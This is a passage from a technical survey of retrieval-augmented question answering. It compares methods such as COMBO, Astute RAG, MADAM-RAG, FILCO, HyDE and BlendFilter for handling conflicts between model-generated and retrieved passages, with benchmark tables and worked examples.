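| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6 | 42.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 | 24.8 | 19.5 |

Some of the misinformation examples resemble the original test, because GPT-5 wrote false evidence to contradict sentences from research abstracts. The scores show that models from 2025 still had trouble with such conflicts, but not whether these models preferred the generated text, since a wrong answer can have other causes.

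For most of the six types, a simple classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states could tell conflicting passages from consistent ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. The hidden states therefore contained information about the conflict, but the model often failed to use it to reach the right answer.

### Order and repetition

For the other three types, the models wrote summaries. Yang and colleagues measured each passage's contribution by calculating how much more probable a summary became when they added that passage to each possible combination of the others. In the ambiguity examples, which had about three passages each, the first passage accounted for 69 per cent of the total contribution for Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers shuffled the passages, whichever came first still accounted for 59 per cent, so the advantage came largely from position. The first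 passage's advantage was smaller for the other two types, but all seven models gave more weight to earlier passages.

Other experiments mostly found that models favour the passage that comes first, but the size of the effect varies. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose the first of two passages 64 to 69 per cent of the time. *HealthContradict* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini tended to answer medical questions better when the correct passage came before the incorrect one. Naphade found that Llama 3.1 70B was only 3.5 per cent more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first.

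Some older models favoured the later passage. On PopQA, Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 33.3 per cent of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8 per cent when it came second. PaLM 2 showed the same pattern less strongly, and order hardly affected GPT-4.

Putting retrieved passages first is a simple precaution for a reader model that favours early text, but it won't remove the preference for generated text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, GPT-3.5's DiffGR on Natural Questions was 0.70 with the generated passage first and still 0.67 with the retrieved passage first. The drop on TriviaQA was larger, from 0.68 to 0.56.

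Yang and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance inside the model. They took its hidden states from reading all the passages together and shifted them towards the average of its states from reading each passage alone. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5 to 38.7 per cent and on misinformation from 27.5 to 35.4 per cent. Like other methods that use hidden states, the method works only on open models.

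Repetition can also give one side an unfair advantage. Naphade gave models up to ten web documents that opposed their answers to yes-or-no questions. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on 62.9 per cent of questions when the documents were distinct and on 69.8 per cent when they were paraphrases. Three other models showed the same pattern. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained a document on each side.

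A generator's repeated drafts tend to duplicate each other, so five drafts that all give 1924 could outweigh one retrieved passage that gives 1931, even though the drafts add no independent evidence. A system that supplies several drafts should remove near-duplicates first or, like COMBO, check the generated passages against retrieved ones.

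## COMBO and Astute RAG: checking generated passages against retrieved ones

COMBO and Astute RAG compare generated passages with retrieved ones before answering the question. An answer that appears in both kinds of passage is more likely to be right, unless both contain the same mistake. COMBO trains small models to pair passages that support the same right answer, while Astute RAG has a large model sort the passages into groups and choose between them.

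### GenRead: merging without a check

GenRead supplied both generated and retrieved passages without comparing them. Yu and colleagues had InstructGPT read its own passages, and they also trained a smaller reader, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), usually on ten passages per question. FiD encodes each passage separately with the question, then uses all the encodings to write an answer.

Yu and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt to make the generated passages less repetitive. They generated one document for each training question and sorted the question-document pairs into clusters by meaning. For each new passage, they used five pairs from a different cluster as examples. On Natural Questions, ten passages written this way contained 61.7 per cent of the accepted answers, compared with 56.6 per cent for ordinary repeated sampling and 67.9 per cent for ten retrieved passages.

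Merging retrieved and generated passages raised EM on three question sets by an average of 5.7 points over retrieved passages alone and 4.4 points over generated passages alone. Accuracy also rose when Yu and colleagues replaced ten retrieved passages with ten generated ones and kept the total the same, so the gain did not come just from more text.

Generated passages can also be easier to use than retrieved ones. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, a retrieved passage said that the ancient games took place at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, while the generated passage said directly that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia.

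This arrangement does not detect conflicts, however. *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about who plays Charlotte in the fourth season of *The Strain*. A retrieved passage correctly named Rhona Mitra, a generated one named Alexandra Breckenridge, and FiD answered Breckenridge. On questions where more than a fifth of the possible pairs of generated and retrieved passages conflicted in this way, adding generated passages made FiD get wrong 16 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly from retrieved passages alone.

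### COMBO's two assumptions and its score

Zhang and colleagues designed COMBO to reduce this harm. The method starts from two assumptions:

- Retrieved passages are true, whether or not they are relevant.
- Generated passages are relevant, whether or not they are true.

The first assumption relies on the collection being Wikipedia. To test the second, the researchers read 100 generated passages for Natural Questions and found a plausible answer in 94 of them. Of those answers, 51 per cent were wrong, so nearly half of the 100 passages gave the reader a plausible but wrong answer.

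If both assumptions hold, each source makes up for the other's weakness. When a retrieved passage and a generated one support the same answer, the retrieved one is probably relevant and the generated one is probably true. COMBO expresses this as a compatibility score for a generated passage *g* and a retrieved passage *r*:

compatibility(*g*, *r*) = P(*r* supports the right answer) × P(*g* supports the right answer, given that *r* does)

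Zhang and colleagues call the first factor evidentiality and the second consistency, and train a separate classifier to estimate each. COMBO judges the retrieved passage first because a generated passage nearly always looks like good evidence, so a classifier that saw only the generated text would have little basis for judging it.

The working version replaces the first factor with a cut-off. If the evidentiality of *r* is above 0.5, the pair's score is its consistency, and otherwise it is zero. In the Port Ellery example, suppose the evidentiality is 0.9 for the retrieved passage that gives 1931 and 0.2 for the one about the harbour wall, so every pair that includes the harbour wall passage scores zero. The 1931 passage might score 0.8 with a generated passage that also gives 1931, and 0.1 with the generated passage that gives 1924. The cut-off worked slightly better than multiplying the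 two probabilities, perhaps because the classifiers' raw probabilities were unreliable.

### Training labels from removed passages

No dataset recorded which passages were compatible, so Zhang and colleagues produced labels automatically. They trained a reader on ten retrieved passages per question, then changed its input and watched whether its answer stayed right. They kept a pair as a training example only if the four results matched one of these patterns:

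| Passages given to the reader | Consistent pair | Conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|
| All ten retrieved | right | right |
| The ten without *r* | wrong | wrong |
| All ten plus *g* | right | wrong |
| The ten without *r*, plus *g* | right | wrong |

In both patterns, removing *r* makes the answer wrong, so *r* must have held the decisive evidence. In a consistent pair, *g* can replace *r*, while in a conflicting pair, *g* misleads the reader even when *r* is present.

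The labels require no human effort, but they measure a passage's effect on one reader, which is not quite the same as whether the passage is true. Many questions also get no labels, because if three of the ten retrieved passages contain the answer, removing one will often change nothing. WebQuestions, a small dataset, produced so few labels that the researchers had to train the classifiers for it on the other datasets first.

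### Pairing every passage and discarding none

COMBO then matches each generated passage with one retrieved passage so that the total compatibility is as high as possible. Choosing the best single pair first can give a worse total, as in this invented case:

| | Retrieved passage 1 | Retrieved passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated passage 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Generated passage 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking the 0.9 pair first leaves only the 0.1 pair, for a total of 1.0. The other matching totals 1.5.

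COMBO gives the reader all the pairs, starting with the most compatible. Zhang and colleagues kept every passage for simplicity and left the removal of incompatible pairs to later work. A false passage therefore still reaches the reader, but lower down the list and next to a retrieved passage.

COMBO puts the generated passage first in every pair, so the reader can learn during training to rely on the retrieved passage when the two disagree. Shuffling the order within pairs lowered COMBO's score on the Natural Questions development set from 52.3 to 50.8, while replacing the optimal matching with a greedy one lowered it only to 51.6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the reader which passage was generated and which was retrieved.

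### Most of the gain came from merging

These are the EM scores with ten passages from each source and the same 770-million-parameter reader. The first three columns are scores on test sets. The HotpotQA column is scores on a development set, whose questions need facts from more than one article.

| Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved only | 46.7 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
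| Generated only | 40.3 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Merged without a check | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
| Paired at random | 53.3 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| COMBO | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

On Natural Questions, merging generated passages with retrieved ones scored 6.0 points higher than using retrieved passages alone, and COMBO added another 1.5. Random pairing gave 0.6 of that 1.5, so the compatibility scores account for about 0.9 points. Better classifiers would not have added much. When Zhang and colleagues used the known answers to pair passages that both contained the correct answer, the score was 55.6, only 1.4 points above COMBO's. The limit seems to come from COMBO's design, which leaves every false passage in the input.

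The researchers checked the classifiers by labelling 150 pairs themselves as compatible, conflicting or lacking evidence. The classifiers' labels matched theirs on 78 per cent of the pairs.

COMBO brought no gain on HotpotQA, partly because some of the dataset's questions ask for a comparison, which a reader can get right from false details. Asked whether Keith Bostic or Jerry Glanville is younger, ChatGPT wrote that Bostic was born in 1956. He was born in 1961, but Glanville was born in 1941, so the answer was still right. On questions that need one fact to find the next, COMBO scored 58.0 and plain merging 57.8. The researchers suggest that a check for such questions should compare each step separately.

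### When the sources conflict most

To see how COMBO copes with disagreement, Zhang and colleagues calculated a conflict rate for each question:

conflict rate = (share of retrieved passages that contain the answer) × (share of generated passages that do not)

If 8 of 10 retrieved passages contain the answer and 8 of 10 generated ones do not, the rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The table gives exact match (EM) scores on the Natural Questions development set.

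| Conflict rate | Share of questions (%) | Retrieved only | Merged | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 22.7 | 45.1 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 15.5 | 52.5 | 59.0 | 59.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.8 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 2.2 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.6 | 61.8 | 56.6 | 61.0 |

In the most conflicted group, retrieval alone scored 61.8. Merging in the generated passages lowered the score to 56.6, and COMBO recovered most of the loss, reaching 61.0. Zhang and colleagues write that COMBO consistently improves on retrieval alone at high conflict rates, but their figures for this group don't support that. The group has about 140 of the development set's roughly 8,800 questions, so the gap between COMBO and retrieval alone is roughly one question.

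Generated text raised the score by six points or more on the 94 per cent of questions with a conflict rate below 0.3, so leaving it out altogether would be a poor response. A system also cannot use the conflict rate to decide when to leave it out, because calculating the rate requires knowing the right answer.

### Astute RAG: grouping passages by what they support

COMBO needs a reader and classifiers trained for the purpose, so it doesn't suit models that companies offer only as a service. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, used prompts alone, with one model for every step:

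1. The model writes a passage from its parametric knowledge, or says that it doesn't know.
2. It receives this passage with ten retrieved ones, each labelled as its own memory or as external. It groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and leaves out irrelevant ones.
3. It proposes an answer for each group, gives each answer a confidence score and selects the one with the best support.

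In the standard version, one prompt covers steps 2 and 3. The model can say "I don't know" instead of writing a passage, which already works as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a passage for only 69 per cent of questions, whereas COMBO used ten generated passages for every question.

In one published example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi. In step 2, the model put four retrieved passages that named Jason Lee in one group, and put its own passage with one retrieved passage in a second group for Levi. It set aside the other five retrieved passages as irrelevant. It then gave Lee a confidence of 95 per cent and Levi 25 per cent, and correctly answered Lee.

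COMBO's basic idea would have failed here because a generated passage and a retrieved one seemed to support the same wrong answer. Comparing all the groups helped.

### How well Astute RAG chooses

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,042 questions from four datasets, with passages from Google Search. About 70 per cent of those passages did not directly contain the right answer. The scores below are the percentage of responses that contained an accepted answer. Self-Route lets the model decide whether to use the retrieved passages.

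| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-Large | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Retrieved passages | 55.5 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| Retrieved and generated, no check | 53.6 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 48.7 |
| Self-Route | 58.1 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

Merging generated and retrieved passages without a check lowered the scores of Claude and Mistral-Large, although it had helped the FiD readers a great deal. The difference may arise because only the FiD readers were trained on mixed passages. With Mistral-Nemo, the smallest model at 12 billion parameters, Astute RAG gained almost nothing over Self-Route. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a model that reasons and follows instructions well.

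Claude answered 19.2 per cent of the questions correctly either with retrieved passages or without them, but not both. In these conflicts, the unaided answer was right 47.4 per cent of the time and the answer from retrieved passages 52.6 per cent. Always trusting the same source would therefore have resolved the conflicts about as well as choosing at random.

Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80 per cent of these cases, compared with 52.6 per cent for always trusting retrieval. This difference adds (0.80 − 0.526) × 19.2, or about 5.3 points, to the score over all the questions, which is most of Claude's 6.2-point gain. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would have given a score of 64.6 overall, only 2.9 points above Astute RAG.

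Astute RAG was also much less sensitive to bad retrieval. In a separate test, Claude received five unhelpful passages for each question. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation scored more than 50 points lower than Claude did with no passages. Astute RAG came close to the no-passage score, and the other methods stayed well below it. The test suits a method that can fall back on parametric knowledge, because Claude could answer many of the questions without passages. It doesn't show what would happen if Claude's parametric knowledge and the retrieved passages were both wrong.

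In comparisons on Gemini, retrieved passages alone scored 53.7. Adding generated passages and filtering out irrelevant ones, without grouping the rest, raised the score to 57.9, and the full method reached 59.2. This suggests that grouping contributed 1.3 points of the 5.5-point gain, and that most of the rest came from combining the sources and dropping irrelevant text. Removing the labels that distinguished memory from external passages lowered the score by 0.6 points.

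### Debate between models over conflicting documents

Astute RAG selects one answer, which is a mistake if the question has several correct answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs, a set of 500 such questions. For example, if a question asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the professor. A third may give the false year 1998, and others may be irrelevant.

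Each question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents on average, and some valid answers have more supporting documents than others. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the right name or date in a real one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, combines the responses into a joint answer with an explanation. The copies then receive this summary and can revise their answers. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no copy changes its answer. Reading the documents separately prevents three that support one valid answer from outweighing a single document that supports another.

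The table compares the methods on RAMDocs, FaithEval and AmbigDocs. FaithEval has documents that contradict each other on questions with a single right answer, while AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions and no deliberate falsehoods.

| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, all documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
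| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all documents in one prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG improved results when a question had one correct answer but worsened them when it had several, especially with GPT-4o-mini. MADAM-RAG did best throughout, but on RAMDocs it beat a single prompt by only two or three points. That gain takes much more computation, since a question with five or six documents can need about 20 model calls over three rounds.

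When Wang and colleagues increased the number of documents supporting the same false answer from one to three, every method became less accurate. Accuracy fell by 46 per cent for both Astute RAG and the single prompt. MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate.

*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents, but is not clearly stronger than its predecessor. It extracts a candidate answer from each document, then groups the candidates by fixed rules. It beat single-prompt methods on the original test, but a simple rule-based extractor scored perfectly there because the documents followed regular templates. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, X-MADAM-RAG did worse than a single prompt. TRACE, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), trains the model to choose between parametric and retrieved knowledge as it answers, without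 a separate comparison.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources contain different mistakes. Suppose that, on questions like the one about Port Ellery, a retrieved passage gives a wrong date 5 per cent of the time and a generated passage 50 per cent. If the errors are independent and two wrong dates match one time in ten, both passages are right in 47.5 per cent of cases and share a wrong date in 0.25 per cent. When they agree on a date, it is therefore right 99.5 per cent of the time.

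Now suppose the generator learned from the same pages that the system retrieves, so it repeats every error in them. The generated and retrieved passages are both right in 50 per cent of cases and share a wrong date in 5 per cent. A date on which they agree is right only 91 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the retrieved passage alone. Accuracy falls because requiring agreement keeps all the retrieved errors but discards the correct dates that the generator gets wrong.

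Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. This rises to 2.1 per cent at a correlation of 0.25, the average the researchers measured for models' answers, and can reach 5 per cent. The researchers tested 15 open models in pairs and found that up to 37 per cent of the claims both models accepted were false.

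Using a generator and a reader from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one way of reading the models' internal states, pairing different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the states, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer, so better models won't necessarily make agreement more informative.

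Agreement among one model's own drafts is no more reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so wrong answers were more likely to match than invented dates or names would be.

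A human-written retrieved passage should be a more independent check than a second model, but language models learn from Wikipedia and the web, so an old error there can appear in both the retrieved and the generated passage. On the open web, a model may also have written the retrieved page, which undermines COMBO's first assumption. Shared errors also do more harm than other errors. Kawada and Kellis found that errors typical of a model lowered its accuracy more than the same number of random errors did.

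Several retrieved pages may also be based on the same source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9 per cent of 200,000 news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They then showed models 80 false claims about invented people, supported either by one report or by three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21 per cent of the claims with one report and 90 per cent with three. A note that all three reports came from one wire story made little difference to phi4, but with the note Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims.

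A system can reduce this effect by keeping only one report from each set of copies. A standard text-similarity check caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions rewritten by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how many of the people, places and organisations named in a report were missing from an earlier, similar one. A report that adds no new names is probably a rewrite. This measure separated model-written rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99), but it identified only 17 per cent of the real articles that drew on the same source.

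The researchers tested both checks together on about 15,000 real articles with inserted claims, keeping one report from each set. This reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67 per cent to 9 per cent for copies and 14 per cent for rewrites. It also reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. When the rewrites also contained invented details, phi4 still accepted 34 per cent of the false claims, because new names make a copy look like an independent report.

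## FILCO and BlendFilter: removing passages and sentences before the answer

COMBO leaves every passage in the prompt, including the false ones. A filter can instead delete text before it reaches the reader. FILCO deletes all but the most useful sentences of the retrieved passages. BlendFilter uses generated text only to improve the search, then has the model discard unhelpful results, so the reader never receives the generated text.

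### How FILCO learns which sentence to keep

Even a passage that contains the answer consists mostly of other material. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained one model to copy out the useful sentences and a second to answer from them. To make training examples for the first model, they scored every sentence in the retrieved passages using the known answer and kept the best one. They tried three scores:

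- String inclusion: whether the sentence contains the answer.
- Word overlap: how many words the sentence shares with the answer or, in fact-checking, with the claim.
- Probability ratio: how much the sentence raises the reader's probability of the right answer.

For a question *q*, right answer *o* and sentence *t*, the third score is:

ratio(*t*) = P(*o* | *q*, *t*) / P(*o* | *q*)

A sentence with a ratio above 1 makes the right answer more probable. Suppose a reader with no supporting text assigns a probability of 0.20 to 1931 being the date of the Port Ellery lamp. This probability and the others are invented.

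| Sentence | Probability of 1931 after reading it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keepers burned oil until 1931, when they fitted the first electric lamp | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Masons finished the harbour wall in 1908 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The first sentence becomes the training target. String inclusion would also choose this sentence, but it would accept "The town's cinema opened in 1931" as well, because that sentence happens to contain the right year. The ratio can distinguish the two, but computing it requires running the reader once for every sentence.

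Which of the three scores worked best depended on the task. On Natural Questions, with Google's Flan-T5 as the reader, string inclusion gave an EM of 44.7, the ratio 39.9 and word overlap 30.0. On FEVER, a set of claims that a model must label as supported or refuted, the ratio gave 95.8 per cent accuracy, word overlap 86.4 and string inclusion 80.9. One false FEVER claim is that horses were domesticated in about 2000 BC. Word overlap picked a sentence about chariot burials from that date, while the ratio picked one that dates domestication to about 3500 BC.

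Once trained, the filter takes only the question and the passages as input, so it could easily keep the false sentence that dates the lamp to 1924. Wang and colleagues tested FILCO on Wikipedia passages, which rarely give a false answer, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would filter generated text.

### What FILCO gained

With one retrieved passage per question, FILCO raised EM on Natural Questions by 4.3 points for Flan-T5 and 8.6 points for Llama 2, compared with giving the reader model the whole passage. Accuracy on FEVER rose by 6.2 and 4.3 points respectively, but the gains on TriviaQA were only 1.1 and 0.2 points. FILCO also shortened the reader model's input by 44 to 64 per cent across six tasks.

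The gain on Natural Questions was larger with five passages. Flan-T5 scored 47.6 with all five in full, 52.9 when a filter could only keep or drop whole passages, and 61.8 with FILCO, so most of the improvement came from removing text within passages. But on FEVER, scores were lower with filtered text from five passages than from one (91.4 against 94.2), which suggests that FILCO did not remove all the harm from lower-ranked passages.

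Wang and colleagues estimate that the reader needs at least 4.7 times less computation with filtered text. This estimate excludes the filter, a model the same size as the reader, which must first read all the passages. Finding the sentence that contains the answer is much of the work of answering, so FILCO in effect reads the passages twice, first with a model trained to locate the answer.

### Scores that depend on knowing the answer

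Some published gains show what a perfect filter could achieve, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the text. In one FILCO experiment, the reader received sentences chosen by string inclusion instead of by the trained filter. The main result of *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Oh and Thorne, 2023) is another example.

Oh and Thorne gave the reader model FiD the top retrieved passage, then the top two, and so on up to 100, and checked whether its answer was right each time. FiD ignores the order of its passages, so if adding the eighth passage turns a right answer into a wrong one, that passage caused the error. They then removed each passage that caused an error, along with the passages after it that did not restore the right answer.

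| Text given to the reader, Natural Questions | EM | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| FILCO test: five passages in full | 47.6 | no |
| FILCO test: sentences chosen by the trained filter | 61.8 | no |
| FILCO test: sentences chosen by string inclusion | 62.0 | yes |
| FiD test: 100 passages | 52.5 | no |
| FiD test: damaging passages removed | 61.8 | yes |
| FiD test: right at any point from 1 to 100 passages | 62.3 | yes |

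The two tests used different readers and different questions, so scores are comparable only within each test. FILCO scores within 0.2 points of its ceiling, so imitating string inclusion more closely would gain little. The top five passages contained the answer for only 74.1 per cent of questions, so better retrieval would probably help more.

Removing damaging passages raised FiD's score by about 10 points on Natural Questions and 5 on TriviaQA. Even when Oh and Thorne limited the filtered text to five passages, FiD scored higher than with all 100 original passages. With two other retrievers, though, removal added only 2 to 3 points on Natural Questions. The ceiling of 62.3 is also generous, since it counts a question as correct if FiD answers it correctly in any of 100 attempts.

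Oh and Thorne could not find the damaging passages without the answer key. Keeping only the passages to which FiD gave the most attention lowered FiD's score. They also trained classifiers to separate damaging passages from helpful ones. The best classifier called nearly every passage helpful and was right 76 per cent of the time. Calling every passage helpful would have been right 77 per cent of the time, because that was the share of helpful passages in the test.

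Some of the apparent damage came from faults in the answer key. Of the 100 cases they read, 51 were faults of this kind, such as leaving out an alternative spelling or a second actor who had played the same part. When language models re-marked the answers more leniently, the gap between using all the passages and the ceiling was still about 9 points.

### HyDE: searching with a passage and then discarding it

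Another way to protect the reader from false generated text is to use that text only in the search. Many retrievers, like Knowledge Card's relevance filter, choose the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Without training on labelled searches, they work poorly because a short question doesn't look much like the passage that answers it. In *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) instead had a model write a passage that answers the question, then searched for real passages like it. They called the method HyDE, for hypothetical document embeddings.

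If *f* turns text into a vector and the model writes *N* passages *d*₁ to *d*_N, HyDE searches with their average, including the question:

**v** = [*f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*_N) + *f*(*q*)] / (*N* + 1)

A generated passage that dates the Port Ellery lamp to 1924 is still about the right lighthouse and lamp, so its vector should lie near that of the real passage, which gives 1931. Gao and colleagues expect the conversion to a vector to lose details such as a wrong date. After the search, the system discards the generated passage and gives the reader only the results. If the collection also held a page with the 1924 date, the search could return that page too.

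HyDE greatly improved Contriever, a retriever that had no training on labelled searches. On a 2019 set of web queries, it raised Contriever's nDCG@10 score from 44.5 to 61.3. This measure runs up to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. A version of Contriever trained on labelled searches scored 62.1 without HyDE. Adding HyDE raised that score to 67.4 with InstructGPT as the generator, but lowered it to 60.2 with the much smaller Flan-T5.

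### When generated queries hurt

HyDE assumes that the generated passage only needs to resemble the evidence. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the passage helps because the model already knows the evidence. They had GPT-4o-mini write passages for claims from FEVER, then check whether any generated sentence followed from the evidence that annotators had chosen. At least one sentence did for 83.5 per cent of the claims.

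With HyDE, the top five results contained 40.0 per cent of the right evidence for those claims and 23.4 per cent for the others. Without HyDE, Contriever found 26.8 per cent across all the claims. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method works consistently only when the model can roughly write the evidence itself. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because claims the model knows nothing about are probably harder to search for by any method, and the 26.8 per cent covers easy and hard claims together.

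Abe, Takeoka and colleagues made the fairer comparison in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025). They divided questions by whether Llama 3 8B could answer them unaided, then measured how the search changed within each group when they added to the query a passage the model had written. BM25 is a standard retriever that matches words, and MS MARCO is a set of web search queries.

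| Retriever and question set | Change in nDCG@10, model lacks the answer | Change, model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, Natural Questions | +7.42 | +9.44 |
| BM25, MS MARCO | −1.13 | +4.00 |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | −2.34 | +2.52 |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | −14.10 | −8.24 |

Knowing the answer helped in every row, but the choice of retriever mattered at least as much. A word-matching retriever benefits from extra terms even when some are wrong. The large losses on MS MARCO fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a small generator can make a good retriever worse. Only rewording the question did less harm, with losses of 7.13 and 3.39 points in the last row, presumably because it requires less knowledge.

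When a query is ambiguous, the generator tends to write about its most popular meaning. On a set of web searches, keywords from the model improved the top ten results for highly ambiguous queries but reduced the share of relevant pages among the top 100 by 17.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for less ambiguous queries.

A generated query can also steer the search towards evidence for the model's first guess. *HYPER* (2026) describes a method for medical questions that counters this by writing several queries. Only one is for finding support for the guess, and the others are for finding facts that would distinguish it from the alternatives. The method adds two model calls and two searches per question.

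### BlendFilter: three queries and a filter

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BlendFilter*, combined generated queries with a filter. The method is for questions that need facts from several articles, and it sends three queries to the retriever:

1. The original question.
2. The question plus an answer that the model reasoned out from a first round of retrieved passages.
3. The question plus an answer that the model wrote from parametric knowledge alone.

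The same model then filters each query's results separately, because a larger pool is harder to filter, and keeps the passages relevant to the question. It answers from the remaining passages. By this count, a question takes six model calls and three searches, compared with one of each for plain retrieval.

One question asks which role an actress from the series *SuperMansion* played in *Workaholics*. The first two queries found the article on *SuperMansion*. The third found the article on the actress, Jillian Bell, because the model had supplied information missing from the question.

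With GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, BlendFilter had an exact-match score of 50.8 on HotpotQA, compared with 45.0 for the best rival method and 43.4 for ordinary retrieval with step-by-step reasoning. It also led on the other two question sets. With Qwen-7B, it led on two of the three sets, but on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, it scored slightly lower than the model without retrieval (65.6 against 65.8 per cent).

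An ablation removed each query in turn. The scores are again EM on HotpotQA, with two different retrievers.

| Queries used | ColBERT v2 (vector search) | BM25 (word matching) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| Without the original question | 47.6 | 41.0 |
| Without the query built from retrieved passages | 44.2 | 38.8 |
| Without the query built from parametric knowledge | 49.6 | 39.8 |

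The query based on parametric knowledge contributed least with the better retriever, adding 1.2 points, or about six of the 500 questions. Adding an answer built from retrieved passages to the query helped much more.

The table doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Wang and colleagues judged the filter by the share of relevant passages among those it kept. That share rose, but they did not report how good the answers were with all three queries and no filter. The 5.8-point lead over the best competing method could therefore come mostly from better searching.

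### Asking the model or reading its activations

BlendFilter relies on the model's own judgement of each passage, which can be very poor in small models. In *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B whether passages were helpful and compared its replies with two other signals, the probability of its output and the hidden states described earlier. For the hidden states, they trained simple classifiers on the final layer's values for the last token of the prompt, using about 100 examples per class.

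The table gives accuracy in per cent, as a range over the versions of each method. Guessing would score about 50.

| Judgement | Asking | Output probability | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the answer? | 47–54 | 55–69 | 75–78 |
| Is the passage helpful, if the model doesn't know? | 55–68 | 50–62 | 79–81 |
| Is the passage helpful, if the model does know? | 55–68 | 50–60 | 81–85 |
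| Does the passage agree with what the model knows? | 41–50 | 50 | 91–95 |

When prompted to judge passages, Mistral labeled almost all of them helpful, including those that only shared the question's topic. But its activations differed between helpful and unhelpful passages.

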